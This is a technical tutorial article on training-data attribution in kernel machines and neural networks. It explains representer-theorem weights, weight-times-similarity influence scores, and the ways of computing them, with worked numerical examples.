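# Influence scores built from kernel similarity and training-point weights

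## Kernel models and the two scopes of explanation

Training-data attribution explains a machine-learning model's output in terms of its training examples. For a single prediction, an attribution method gives every training example a score, which is positive if the example raised the output, negative if it lowered it, and near zero if it made little difference. Practitioners use these scores to find mislabelled data, trace errors to their source, and judge how far a model depends on a handful of examples.

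One family of influence scores comes from kernel methods, in which a model predicts by comparing a new case with stored examples from its training data. The case whose prediction needs explaining is called the test point, and each stored example is called a training point. The score multiplies the training point's weight, which is the same for every test point, by a measure of how similar the two points are.

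*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) divides explanations of predictions into two main classes. Explanations by input features identify the parts of the test point that mattered, such as a region of an image, while explanations by training examples identify the training data that led to the prediction.

### Kernels and feature maps

A kernel is a function k(x, z) that takes two inputs and returns a number for their similarity. Not every measure of similarity qualifies. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, require that the number equal an inner product:

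k(x, z) = ⟨φ(x), φ(z)⟩

The feature map φ turns each input into a vector of features. The inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, and zero when they are at right angles. The inputs can be of almost any type. Hofmann and colleagues describe kernels on strings, trees and graphs as well as on lists of numbers.

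An equivalent test needs no feature map. For inputs x_1, …, x_n, the Gram matrix K is the square table of kernel values K_ij = k(x_i, x_j). A symmetric function k is a kernel exactly when, for every finite set of inputs and all real numbers c_1, …, c_n, the sum of c_i c_j K_ij over all pairs (i, j) is at least zero. A function with this property is called positive semidefinite, though many machine-learning papers use "positive definite" for the same property. Every kernel passes this test because the double sum is the squared length of the vector Σ c_i φ(x_i), which cannot be negative.

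The standard example is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / (2σ²))

where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between the inputs and σ is a bandwidth that the modeller chooses. The value is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With σ = 1 it is about 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.0003 at distance 4.

What is the feature map here? For inputs that are single numbers, one can write it down as an endless list:

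φ_m(x) = exp(−x² / (2σ²)) · (x/σ)^m / √(m!), for m = 0, 1, 2, …

Multiplying each feature of x by the matching feature of z and adding the products gives the power series of exp(xz/σ²), and the two factors in front turn that into exp(−(x − z)² / (2σ²)). The list of features is infinite and can't be stored, but this formula gives the kernel directly. An algorithm that uses the data only through inner products can therefore work in an infinite-dimensional feature space without writing down a feature vector. Machine-learning researchers call this the kernel trick.

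### The representer theorem

So far nothing connects kernels with training data in particular. The connection comes from a theorem about fitting.

Fix a kernel. For any input z, the function k(·, z) gives the similarity of every possible input to z; in the Gaussian case it is a smooth bump centred on z. The candidate models are weighted sums of such bumps, centred anywhere at all, together with the limits of such sums. Mathematicians call the resulting collection a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It has its own inner product, fixed by the rule that ⟨k(·, x), k(·, z)⟩ = k(x, z), and from this follows the reproducing property:

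⟨k(·, x), f⟩ = f(x)

The inner product of f with the bump at x is the value of f at x. The inner product also defines a norm, ‖f‖, which measures the size of a function. Under a Gaussian kernel, a function that oscillates rapidly has a large norm, so penalising the norm favours smooth models.

Now suppose that a modeller picks the function f that minimises

loss(f(x_1), …, f(x_n)) + g(‖f‖)

where the loss compares the predictions at the n training points with their labels in any way whatever, and g is a strictly increasing function. By the representer theorem, every minimiser has the form

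f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x)

with one real number α_i for each training point. The search began among functions built from bumps at arbitrary places, and it ends with bumps at the training points only. A model of this form is a kernel machine.

The representer theorem predates its use in machine learning. *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) credits the original result, for squared error and a squared-norm penalty, to Kimeldorf and Wahba, who worked on spline functions around 1970. The 2001 paper extends the result to arbitrary losses and any strictly increasing penalty, with a proof of only a few lines.

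Any candidate f can be written as f = s + v, where s is a weighted sum of the kernels k(·, x_i) at the training points and v is orthogonal to all of those kernels. By the reproducing property, v(x_j) = ⟨k(·, x_j), v⟩ = 0 at every training point x_j, so f and s make the same training predictions and have the same loss. Because s and v are orthogonal, ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖v‖², so any nonzero v increases the penalty without reducing the loss. A minimiser therefore has v = 0 and is a weighted sum of the kernels at the training points.

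The argument requires the penalty to be a strictly increasing function g of the norm, but the loss need not be convex or treat training points separately. If g is allowed to stay flat in places, some minimisers may fall outside the form, although Schölkopf and colleagues note that an equally good minimiser of that form always exists.

Many kernel methods, including the support vector machine, add an unpenalised constant b to the model. Schölkopf and colleagues state a second theorem for this case, in which the solution is the sum over training points plus the unpenalised part. Because b belongs to no training point, the terms of the sum add up to the output minus b, which qualifies any later use of the weights as scores.

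The other qualification is that the weights the theorem guarantees may not be unique. If the same input occurs twice in the training data, its two kernels are the same function, so the predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. For example, weights of 3 and 1 give the same predictions as 2 and 2. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct inputs, the Gram matrix is invertible, so a given function has exactly one set of weights.

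### Weights on features and weights on training points

A kernel machine is a linear model in disguise. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, describe the idea as transforming the inputs with a fixed nonlinear feature map and then running linear regression on the result. Seen this way, the model is f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where the vector w has one weight for each feature. These are the primal weights. The numbers α_i, one for each training point, are the dual weights. A single equation links them:

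w = Σ α_i φ(x_i)

Substituting it into ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ gives back Σ α_i k(x_i, x), so the two descriptions make identical predictions.

Hofmann and colleagues describe a classifier simple enough to show both at once. It averages the feature vectors of each class's training points and assigns a test point to the class with the nearer average. In primal terms, w is the difference between the positive and negative averages, a direction in feature space. In dual terms, every positive point has weight 1/n₊ and every negative point has weight −1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the sizes of the classes. Because all positive points have the same weight, their effects on a given prediction differ only through their similarity to the test point. Methods such as the support vector machine produce uneven weights, many of which are often exactly zero.

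The choice between the two descriptions depends partly on computation. The primal description has one weight per feature, and so infinitely many for the Gaussian kernel, while the dual always has n weights. But the time needed to evaluate the dual sum grows in proportion to its number of terms. Random features are one way to avoid this. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that a modeller can approximate many kernels with a finite list of m random features and keep only a primal vector of length m. The computation needed for a prediction then no longer depends on the size of the training set. The running model doesn't use the training points directly, although the vector is still a weighted sum of their features.

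The difference is larger for explanation. A dual weight belongs to a training example that a person can look up, such as an image, document or patient record, while a primal weight belongs to a coordinate of feature space that may have no meaning to anyone. In the literature on kernel-based influence scores, "global weights" and "global importance" refer to the dual weights. A reader used to linear regression could easily expect them to refer to the primal weights, since the coefficients on the variables are usually treated as the global explanation there.

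Beaglehole and colleagues explain their kernel model for tabular data in terms of its input features. They average over the data how steeply the output changes with each input column, which shows which columns matter for prediction. The model's predictions also decompose into contributions from individual training points.

### Local and global

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour across the range of inputs it will receive. Both can use training examples, as the textbook chapter *Influential Instances* illustrates with a classifier that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements.

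The chapter's author removed each of the 222 training penguins in turn, refitted the model, and recorded the change in the predicted probability of "female". The average size of that change across the whole dataset measures a penguin's global influence on the model. The most influential penguin moved the predictions by 1.2 percentage points on average. The change in the prediction for penguin number 8 alone measures local influence on that case. Penguins with deep bills had the most influence overall, while those with deep bills and a high body mass had the most influence on the prediction for number 8.

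In that example the global figure is an average of local ones, so its scope is clear. The training-point weight α_i of a kernel machine is a different sort of quantity, and calling it "global" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. The first is that the weight is the same for every test point, which is true by construction because α_i does not depend on the test point x. The second is that the weight is about the whole model, which implies that a training point with a large weight matters a great deal to how the model behaves. *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) combines the two in one definition, where "global sample importance" both quantifies a training point's importance to the model and does not vary with the test sample.

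A training point's weight is the same for every test point, but this does not make it a measure of the point's importance to the whole model. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, a training point with weight 10 that lies at least 4 units from every test point the model will ever receive adds less than 0.004 to any prediction. A training point with weight 0.5 that lies one unit from half of the test points adds about 0.3 to each of those predictions. Ranking by weight places the first point far above the second, even though the first has almost no effect on the model's predictions. How much the weights can still show about a whole model is disputed.

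The similarity k(x_i, x), which Tsai and colleagues call the "local importance" of a training point, varies with the test point. But a Gaussian kernel value depends only on the two inputs and the bandwidth, not on the labels or a fitted model, so it can't explain a prediction on its own.

### Measuring influence by removal

The penguin example rests on a notion of influence that owes nothing to kernels, and researchers often judge kernel scores against it. The leave-one-out effect of a training point is the prediction of the full model minus the prediction after someone removes that point and refits the model. A positive effect means that the point's presence raised the prediction. (*Influential Instances* takes absolute values, which discards the direction.)

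The effect of removing a training point and refitting generally differs from the point's term in the kernel sum, α_i k(x_i, x). Deleting that term while holding the other weights fixed would lower the output by exactly the term's value, but refitting can change the other weights, and the weight on a near-duplicate of the missing point may shift to offset most of the loss.

Refitting is also slow. By the chapter's estimate, if a model takes a day to train on 1,000 points, computing all its leave-one-out effects one run at a time would take almost three years. An influence function is a formula that approximates the effect of removing or reweighting a training point without refitting. It uses the slope of the loss at that point and the curvature of the total loss around the fitted parameters. It requires a twice-differentiable loss, which rules out tree-based models such as random forests.

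A case-deletion test evaluates a scoring method rather than a single training point. The experimenter removes the points that the method ranks highest, retrains the model, and measures how far the prediction moves. Tsai and colleagues, for instance, delete the points with the most negative scores, in steps of 2 per cent up to 10 per cent of the training set, and expect the prediction to rise. Because the points are removed together, a method can do well on the test by finding an influential group, even when removing any single member would hardly change the prediction.

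## The score: weight multiplied by similarity

A kernel machine's output, f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x), has one term for each training point. Kernel-based attribution scores the training point x_i by its term, α_i k(x_i, x), which is its contribution to the prediction at x.

Yeh and colleagues named training points by the sign of their score. Excitatory points raise the output being explained, and inhibitory points lower it. In one of their examples, an image classifier mistook an antelope for a deer. Many of the most inhibitory training images showed an antelope with another animal and were labeled as the other animal.

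The sign of a training point's score depends on both its weight and its similarity to the test point. A Gaussian similarity is always positive, so the score has the same sign as the weight. The linear kernel k(x, z) = ⟨x, z⟩ can be negative, so a training point with a negative weight raises the output when its similarity to the test point is also negative.

### The weight as a scaled residual

The weights come from fitting. Suppose that a modeller chooses f to minimise

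(1/n) Σ loss(y_i, f(x_i)) + (λ/2)‖f‖²

where y_i is the label of training point i and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. In primal terms f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, and the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖². At the minimum the gradient with respect to w is zero:

(1/n) Σ s_i φ(x_i) + λw = 0

Here s_i is the slope of the loss at training point i, meaning the rate at which the loss grows as f(x_i) increases. Solving for w gives a weighted sum of the training points' feature vectors, with weights

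α_i = −s_i / (nλ)

A training point therefore has a large weight when a small change in the model's output there would change the loss a lot. Tsai and colleagues obtain the same expression for a kernel model fitted to another model's outputs. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, also derive it for linear models whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. This penalty changes the similarity but not the formula for the weight.

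Kernel ridge regression uses the squared loss ½(y − f)², whose slope is f − y. This gives

α_i = (y_i − f(x_i)) / (nλ)

The weight is the residual, label minus prediction, divided by nλ. The prediction f(x_i) is itself a sum over all the weights, so the n equations have to hold together. Multiplying each by nλ and collecting terms gives a linear system,

(K + nλI) α = y

where K is the Gram matrix and I the identity matrix. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, solve for their weights in exactly this form. Other papers scale the penalty differently. Beaglehole and colleagues write λ where this formula has nλ, while Yeh and colleagues divide by 2nλ because their penalty lacks the factor of one half. The same value of λ can thus stand for different amounts of regularisation, and the size of a weight is informative only in comparison with other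 weights in the same model.

A residual can be large for different reasons. With a Gaussian kernel and nλ = 0.5, the equation for a training point labelled +1 that lies far from all the others reduces to 1.5α = 1, so its weight α is about 0.67. The model's output there is also about 0.67, because the penalty shrinks it and no other training point raises it. If six points instead share one location, five labelled +1 and one labelled −1, the model outputs about 0.62 there. The five points labelled +1 have weights of 0.77 each, and the point labelled −1 has a weight of −3.23. Mislabelled examples tend to look like that sixth point, but so do unusual examples with correct labels, so the weight isn't enough to distinguish them.

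A model with no training error can still have nonzero weights. As λ approaches zero, so do the residuals, but the ratio of each residual to λ approaches a finite value. For a Gaussian kernel and distinct inputs, the weights approach the solution of Kα = y, which reproduces every label exactly.

### A worked example

Three training points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, with labels +1, +1 and −1. The kernel is k(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)²/2), and nλ = 0.5. The similarity between the first two points is 0.607, between the last two 0.135, and between the outer two 0.011. Each point has similarity 1 to itself, to which the ridge penalty adds 0.5. The system to solve is

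1.500 α_1 + 0.607 α_2 + 0.011 α_3 = 1

0.607 α_1 + 1.500 α_2 + 0.135 α_3 = 1

0.011 α_1 + 0.135 α_2 + 1.500 α_3 = −1

The solution is approximately α = (0.450, 0.550, −0.720). We can check this using the model's outputs at the three training points, which are 0.775, 0.725 and −0.640. Subtracting them from the labels leaves residuals of 0.225, 0.275 and −0.360, and dividing the residuals by 0.5 gives back the weights.

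The point at 3 has the largest weight because it is the only negative point and gets little support from the others. The positive points are close together, so each raises the output at the other, and neither needs as large a weight. The positive point at 1 has the larger weight of the two because it is nearer to the negative point, which lowers the output there.

The table gives the contributions for two test points, one at 2 and one at 0.5.

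| Training point | Label | Weight | Similarity to x = 2 | Contribution at x = 2 | Similarity to x = 0.5 | Contribution at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0.450 | 0.135 | 0.061 | 0.882 | 0.397 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.550 | 0.607 | 0.333 | 0.882 | 0.485 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.720 | 0.607 | −0.436 | 0.044 | −0.032 |
| Sum | | | | −0.042 | | 0.850 |

At x = 2 the contributions sum to −0.042, which puts the test point just inside the negative class. Two of them, 0.333 and −0.436, are much larger than the sum but nearly cancel. A test point far from all the training data could have the same output, because every contribution there is close to zero. A reader needs the individual contributions to tell whether the training data near a test point conflict or are absent.

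At x = 0.5 the output is 0.850, and nearly all of it comes from the two positive points. The point at 3 has the largest weight in the model but the smallest effect of the three here, because its similarity to the test point has dropped from 0.607 to 0.044. Its weight is still −0.720.

### Logistic regression and support vector machines

A different loss has a different slope, and so gives different weights. In kernel logistic regression the output f(x) is the log-odds of the positive class, and the model converts it to a probability p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. With labels coded as 1 and 0, its slope is p − y, so

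α_i = (y_i − p(x_i)) / (nλ)

This weight is again a scaled residual, with a probability in place of the raw output. If the model classifies a point correctly with 99 per cent confidence, the weight has magnitude 0.01/(nλ). If it is equally confident but wrong, the magnitude is 0.99/(nλ). The magnitude is always greater than zero and less than 1/(nλ).

The contributions add up on the log-odds scale, so each one's effect on the probability depends on the sum of the other terms. A contribution of 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the other terms sum to 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 if they sum to 4.

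The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f), with labels of +1 and −1. This loss is zero once the output is on the correct side and at least 1 in size, a threshold that defines the margin. The slope is zero beyond the margin and −y inside it, which sorts the training points into three groups:

- A point beyond the margin has a weight of zero.
- A point that falls short of the margin, including any misclassified point, has a weight of y_i/(nλ), however badly the model fits it.
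- A point exactly on the margin has a weight somewhere between these two values. The hinge loss has a kink there and no single slope, so the weight depends on the condition that the output at that point be exactly +1 or −1.

In *TREX*, Brophy and Lowd (2020) use both models to explain tree ensembles. Their cap, C, corresponds to 1/(nλ) here. They keep the label separate and write the contribution as α_i y_i k(x_i, x), with α_i between 0 and C, so the signed weight in our notation is α_i y_i. They note that most training points contribute to every explanation from logistic regression, while an explanation from a support vector machine involves only the points with non-zero weights (the support vectors) and takes less computation.

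The next table shows how the three losses treat a training point labelled +1, depending on its fitted output, when nλ = 0.5.

| Output at the training point | Ridge weight | Logistic weight | Support vector weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.00 | 1.46 | 2 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.54 | between 0 and 2 |
| 2 | −2.00 | 0.24 | 0 |

The last row is easy to misread when the weights come from a ridge classifier. Squared loss penalises an output of 2 for a label of 1 as much as an output of 0, so a positive example whose output is above 1 gets a negative weight even though the model classifies it correctly. With a Gaussian kernel, that example is then an inhibitory point for the positive class. This can't happen with the other two losses, because each weight is either zero or has the same sign as its label.

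Refitting the three-point example with logistic loss gives weights of about 0.568, 0.599 and −0.702. They are close to the ridge weights and rank in the same order by size, but the output at x = 2 becomes +0.015, so x = 2 falls on the other side of the boundary. The support vector machine places all three training points exactly on the margin, with weights of 0.497, 0.850 and −1.121, and its output at x = 2 is −0.097. Its weights solve Kα = y, so the ridge weights approach them as the penalty goes to zero.

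Suppose the training set also contained a fourth point at 0.5, labelled +1, with nλ still at 0.5. The support vector machine's output there is already 1.14, beyond the margin, so the new point would have a weight of zero and the model would stay the same. The new point would therefore have a score of zero for a test point at 0.5, even though the two are identical. The ridge model outputs 0.850 there, so it would give the new point a positive weight.

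### Several classes and the constant term

A classifier with c classes has c outputs, and each training point has a weight for each output. The labels form a table with n rows and c columns, as in the kernel machines of Beaglehole and colleagues, and the weights α_ij form another table of the same shape. Training point i contributes α_ij k(x_i, x) to the output for class j. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes explaining the prediction of one class by looking only at that class's element of each training point's term.

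For the usual multi-class version of logistic regression, the weight is

α_ij = (y_ij − p_ij) / (nλ)

where y_ij is 1 for the point's true class and 0 for the others, and p_ij is the predicted probability. Take a training image of a cat to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for bird. With nλ = 0.5 its weights are 0.8, −0.6 and −0.2. They always sum to zero because both the labels and the probabilities sum to 1. With a Gaussian kernel, then, every training point is excitatory for its own class and inhibitory for every other, most strongly for the class with which the model confuses it.

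A user often wants to know why the model preferred one class to another. The probabilities depend only on differences between the outputs, so the score for "cat rather than dog" is this image's contribution to the cat output minus its contribution to the dog output, or (0.8 + 0.6) k(x_i, x). The cat contribution alone would understate the image's influence on that choice.

If the model includes a constant term, as in Σ α_i k(x_i, x) + b, and the penalty does not apply to b, the slope of the total loss with respect to b must also be zero at the minimum, so the weights sum to zero. Suykens, De Brabanter and colleagues derive this condition for a kernel model with squared loss in *Weighted least squares support vector machines* (2002), and show that each weight is proportional to the residual at its training point.

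Adding a constant b to the three-point ridge model changes the weights to 0.359, 0.475 and −0.834, with b = 0.183. At x = 2 the contributions are 0.049, 0.288 and −0.506, which sum to −0.169. Adding b brings the output to +0.014, so the model predicts the opposite class from the one the contributions alone would indicate. An explanation that lists the contributions should therefore also report b.

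One way round this is to add 1 to the kernel, which builds a penalised constant into the sum. Each training point then contributes α_i(k(x_i, x) + 1), and the contributions again add up to the whole output. However, similarity no longer fades to zero with distance, so every training point affects every prediction.

### How the two factors combine

Yeh and colleagues observe that a contribution is large only if the weight and the similarity are both large. This is a good rule of thumb, and its exceptions are informative.

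A training point with a large weight and a high similarity to the test point dominates the prediction, as the point at 3 does at x = 2. If the model fits such a point badly, for example because its label is wrong, predictions for nearby test points become less accurate.

A large weight and a low similarity usually give a small score, as with the point at 3 when x = 0.5. But the score is a product, so a large enough weight can make up for a low similarity. Ridge regression doesn't cap the weights. In the example's setting, an isolated training point with a label of 100 would have a weight of about 67, and at a distance of 3, where the similarity is 0.011, it would still contribute 0.74. Logistic regression and the support vector machine prevent this by capping every weight at 1/(nλ).

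A small weight and a high similarity typically occur together in crowded regions where the labels agree. If 100 identical training points have the label +1 and lie far from everything else, each has a ridge weight of just under 0.01 when nλ = 0.5. A test point in the same place receives less than 0.01 from each of them, but together they produce an output of 0.995. A list of the ten highest-scoring training points would account for a tenth of that prediction. The individual scores are correct, but none of them shows how much evidence supports the prediction, because that evidence is divided among all 100 points.

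When both factors are small, the contribution is negligible. At x = 3 the training point at 0 adds 0.005.

Explanation by nearest neighbours uses similarity alone and shows the user the training points most similar to the test point. At x = 2, the training points at 1 and 3 are equally similar, so similarity can't rank them, but the weights rank the negative point higher. Similarity alone can also support a different prediction from the model's. If each of the three training points votes for its own label in proportion to its similarity, the total at x = 2 is 0.135 + 0.607 − 0.607 = 0.135, which is positive, while the ridge model's output is negative. Brophy and Lowd include a nearest-neighbour model built on the same kernel among their baselines, which helps to separate the effect of the weights from that of the kernel.

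Ranking by weight alone ignores how similar each training point is to the test point. In the example, it gives the order 3, 1, 0 for every test point, which matches the order of the contributions at x = 2 but not at x = 0.5.

Such a ranking can be useful even without a particular test point. In *Sparse Least Squares Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, Suykens, Lukas and Vandewalle used it to shrink a squared-loss classifier, in which almost no weight is exactly zero. They repeatedly removed the 5 per cent of training points with the smallest weights and refitted the model. On 500 artificial points from two overlapping clusters, they could reduce the training set to 100 points without losing performance, even after deliberately mislabelling ten points. When the clusters overlapped more, they could remove fewer points. The remaining points lay both near the boundary and far from it, unlike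 the support vectors of an ordinary support vector machine.

Refitting affects this result because it lets the remaining points make up for the dropped ones. The experiment shows that small-weight points are often replaceable, which is weaker than showing that they contribute little.

The later paper by Suykens and colleagues treats a large weight first as grounds for suspicion and then as a sign that a point matters to the model. They fitted a curve to 300 noisy points, three of them outliers, and the outliers stood out by their residuals. A second fit multiplies each point's squared error by a factor that is 1 for ordinary residuals and falls to 0.0001 for residuals more than three robust standard deviations from zero. The new weight is the new residual multiplied by that factor and divided by nλ, so an outlier can keep a large residual and still have almost no weight. The pruning stage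 then starts from these corrected weights and keeps the points where they are largest.

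## How the training-point weights are obtained for a trained model

Fitting a kernel machine produces its training-point weights, but a trained neural network's parameters don't belong to particular training examples. Scoring the network's training data in the same way therefore requires first working out a weight for each example.

In 2018 Yeh and colleagues showed how to get the training-point weights from the last layer. In most classifiers the earlier layers turn an input x into a feature vector φ(x), and the last layer multiplies φ(x) by a matrix W with one row for each class. The softmax function then turns the product Wφ(x), called the pre-activation output, into class probabilities.

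### An exact split at the last layer

Suppose that training minimises

(1/n) Σ loss(y_i, Wφ(x_i)) + λ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. This is an L2 penalty, and it applies only to the last layer. A stationary point is a setting of the parameters at which every gradient is zero, including the gradient with respect to W. Setting that gradient to zero and solving for W, as for a kernel machine, gives the weights

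α_i = −s_i / (2nλ)

where the loss slope s_i now has one entry per class. The output at any test point then splits into contributions:

Wφ(x) = Σ α_i ⟨φ(x_i), φ(x)⟩

The similarity is the inner product of the last-layer features φ. The representer theorem used for kernel machines applies to a minimiser, and we usually can't guarantee that a deep network has reached one. The argument of Yeh and colleagues is more general because it needs only a zero gradient in the last layer. It therefore holds at any stationary point, however many layers produce φ.

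The split of the output is exact, but it leaves out part of the training data's effect because it treats φ as given, even though the same examples shaped φ during training. Removing a training point and retraining the network could change the features of every other point. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* lists this dependence on the final layer as a drawback compared with influence functions, which can use the entire model.

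The split also depends on how precisely training has converged. If the gradient with respect to W is a small matrix G instead of zero, the sum has an error of Gφ(x)/(2λ). With λ = 0.001, this error is 500 times Gφ(x). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent tends to stop before the gradient is small enough, so Yeh and colleagues follow it with a more precise optimiser, which they can run on W alone.

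The weights were tested on a data-cleaning task that used the automobiles and horses from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 40 per cent of the training labels flipped. A logistic regression trained on these labels had a test accuracy of only 0.55. A simulated user then checked training points in order of the size of their weights, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. On average over five random splits, this order recovered as many wrong labels as ranking by influence functions and gave higher test accuracy. Both orders did better than a random one.

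Because the model was a logistic regression, the result is evidence about linear classifiers more than about deep networks. The winning order, ranking by weight, is also the same as ranking by training loss. In logistic regression, the size of a weight is proportional to the gap between the label and the predicted probability, and the training loss rises with that gap.

### Refitting the last layer

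Many networks are trained without a penalty on the last layer. Adding one and retraining could lead to a different stationary point, and the weights would then explain a different model. For these networks, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty, using the original network's outputs as targets instead of the labels.

The refit needs a loss whose minimum reproduces the original activations. For a softmax classifier, this loss is the cross-entropy between the original probabilities q_i and the refitted probabilities p_i. A separate loss for the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, allows the same method to split the output of a hidden layer. Both losses are convex in W. A smaller λ brings the refitted outputs closer to the original ones but can make the refit slower.

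The slope of this cross-entropy for class j is p_ij − q_ij, which gives

α_ij = (q_ij − p_ij) / (2nλ)

The label y_i no longer appears in the expression for the weight, so it affects the weight only through the original network. Each weight now measures how far the penalty has moved the refitted model away from the original network at that training point.

The difference is easy to see in the earlier ridge example, where five training points labelled +1 share a location with one labelled −1, whose weight of −3.23 makes it stand out. Now suppose that we treat this model as a black box and fit a second ridge model to its outputs, with nλ still at 0.5. All six points have the same target, 0.62, so all six get the same weight, about 0.095. The second model imitates the first quite well, with an output of 0.57, but its weights can't show which point has the unusual label. (In their debugging test,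 Yeh and colleagues trained with the penalty on the actual labels, so this problem did not arise.)

They tested the refit on VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on CIFAR-10, with λ = 0.001. The computation took less than a minute, and the correlation between the actual softmax outputs and those rebuilt from the contributions was almost 1 on both training and test images.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the points in the comparison had probabilities near 0 or 1. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, object that this measure, the Pearson correlation, can confuse covariance with faithfulness. Suppose half of the outputs lie near 0 and half near 1, with a random scatter of 0.01 within each half. A surrogate that puts every case in the correct half, but orders the cases within each half at random,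 still has a Pearson correlation of 0.9996.

Engel and colleagues prefer Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of cases that the two models order the same way minus the share that they order differently. In the same example, τ is only about 0.5.

Even close agreement in the outputs doesn't determine the weights. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (2021), Sui, Wu and Sanner repeated the refit on a CIFAR-10 network with four values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.1. For one test image, each value produced a different set of three top-ranked training images. A user who sees only one of these lists can't tell that it depends on λ as well as the network. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* makes a related point. It suggests that because the method needs a regularised last layer, it could count as "intrinsic", meaning that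 the explanation depends on how the model was built.

The refit is clearly faster than influence functions. Yeh and colleagues timed both on 50 test points from CIFAR-10. After a one-off refit of about 7 seconds, scoring all the training points for one test point took 0.1 seconds on average, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. On a set of animal photographs, the refit took 12 seconds and scoring took 0.2 seconds per test point, compared with 173 seconds for influence functions.

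### Surrogate derivative, target derivative and tracking

The refit works with one kernel, the inner product of last-layer features. In their 2023 paper on generalized representers, Tsai and colleagues give three ways to compute the weights for any trained model f and any kernel k.

Their **surrogate derivative** comes from a kernel machine f̂ that imitates f. It minimises

(1/n) Σ loss(f̂(x_i), f(x_i)) + (λ/2)‖f̂‖²

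and the weight is the slope of this loss at the surrogate's own output, with the sign reversed and a scaling factor:

α_i = −(1/(nλ)) · ∂loss(f̂(x_i), f(x_i)) / ∂f̂(x_i)

When the kernel is computed from last-layer features, this is the same refit that Yeh and colleagues use, except for a factor of 2 in the penalty. The contributions sum exactly to the surrogate's output, so they approximate the original model's output only as well as the surrogate does.

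The **target derivative** skips the surrogate and uses the loss with which the developers trained the original model:

α_i = −∂loss(f(x_i), y_i) / ∂f(x_i)

This weight can be computed in one pass through the training data. Tsai and colleagues justify it as an approximation to the surrogate derivative. They argue that the surrogate's outputs f̂ are close to the model's outputs f, and that in a network with low training error f is close to the labels y, so one can replace (f̂, f) in the derivative with (f, y).

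This argument has a gap because two small differences need not be proportional to each other or even have the same sign. With squared loss, the surrogate weight is proportional to f − f̂ and the target weight to y − f, and both differences are small when f, f̂ and y are close together. In the example of six points, the surrogate weights are all 0.095, while the target derivative gives 0.38 for the five correct points and −1.62 for the other. The target derivative reproduces the ridge model's own weights up to a constant factor. It is therefore better to treat the target derivative as a separate method and judge it on its results.

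**Tracking** adds up the loss slopes over the whole course of training. Suppose that gradient descent fits a kernel machine in small batches. Each step changes the function by adding a multiple of k(x_i, ·) for every training point in the batch, and the multiple is the learning rate times the negative slope, divided by the batch size. Adding these multiples over all the steps gives one weight per training point:

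α_i = −Σ_t (η_t / |B_t|) · ∂loss / ∂f_(t−1)(x_i)

The sum runs over the steps t whose batch B_t contains point i, where η_t is the learning rate and f_(t−1) is the function just before step t. The final function is the weighted sum of kernels plus the initial function, which is not attributed to any training point.

For a single isolated training point with label 1 and similarity 1 to itself, the output starts at 0. With squared loss and a step size of 0.5, successive steps add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. After ten steps, the tracked weight, which is the sum of these steps, is 0.999, but the remaining slope, and therefore the target derivative, is only 0.001. If the kernel stays fixed, the output starts at zero, and training continues until the model fits every label, then the tracked weights solve Kα = y, like those of a ridge model as its penalty approaches zero.

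In their experiments, Tsai and colleagues save time by recording the slopes from the original network's training run instead of fitting a separate kernel machine. The exact sum then no longer holds in general, because a network's features change as it learns. Recording the slopes also requires access to the training run, so it can't be done for a model that someone has only downloaded. Sui and colleagues object that scores built from training-time gradients depend on the order of the training data and the optimiser's settings. Two runs that end in similar models could therefore produce different weights.

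### Different weights for the same surrogate

Duplicate training points can trade weight with each other without changing a kernel machine's predictions. For the surrogate, the same freedom is often much larger. Written in terms of α, the condition for a minimum is

K(s/n + λα) = 0

where s is the list of loss slopes at the training points. If the Gram matrix K is invertible, the bracket must be zero and α_i = −s_i/(nλ) is the only solution. If K is singular, the bracket can be any vector v with Kv = 0, so one can add any such v to the weights.

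The surrogate function is the same in every case. Adding v to the weights adds the function Σ v_i k(x_i, ·), whose squared norm, vᵀKv, is zero. By the reproducing property, a function with zero norm is zero everywhere, including at test points outside the training set.

Suppose a model outputs 1, 2 and 3 at training points 1, 2 and 3, and the surrogate uses the linear kernel k(x, z) = xz, squared loss and nλ = 1. The surrogate is then f̂(x) = 0.933x, and the formula gives weights of 0.067, 0.133 and 0.200. But weights of 0.933, 0 and 0 produce the same function. At the test point x = 1, most of the output comes from the training point at 3 under the first set of weights, but all of it comes from the training point at 1 under the second.

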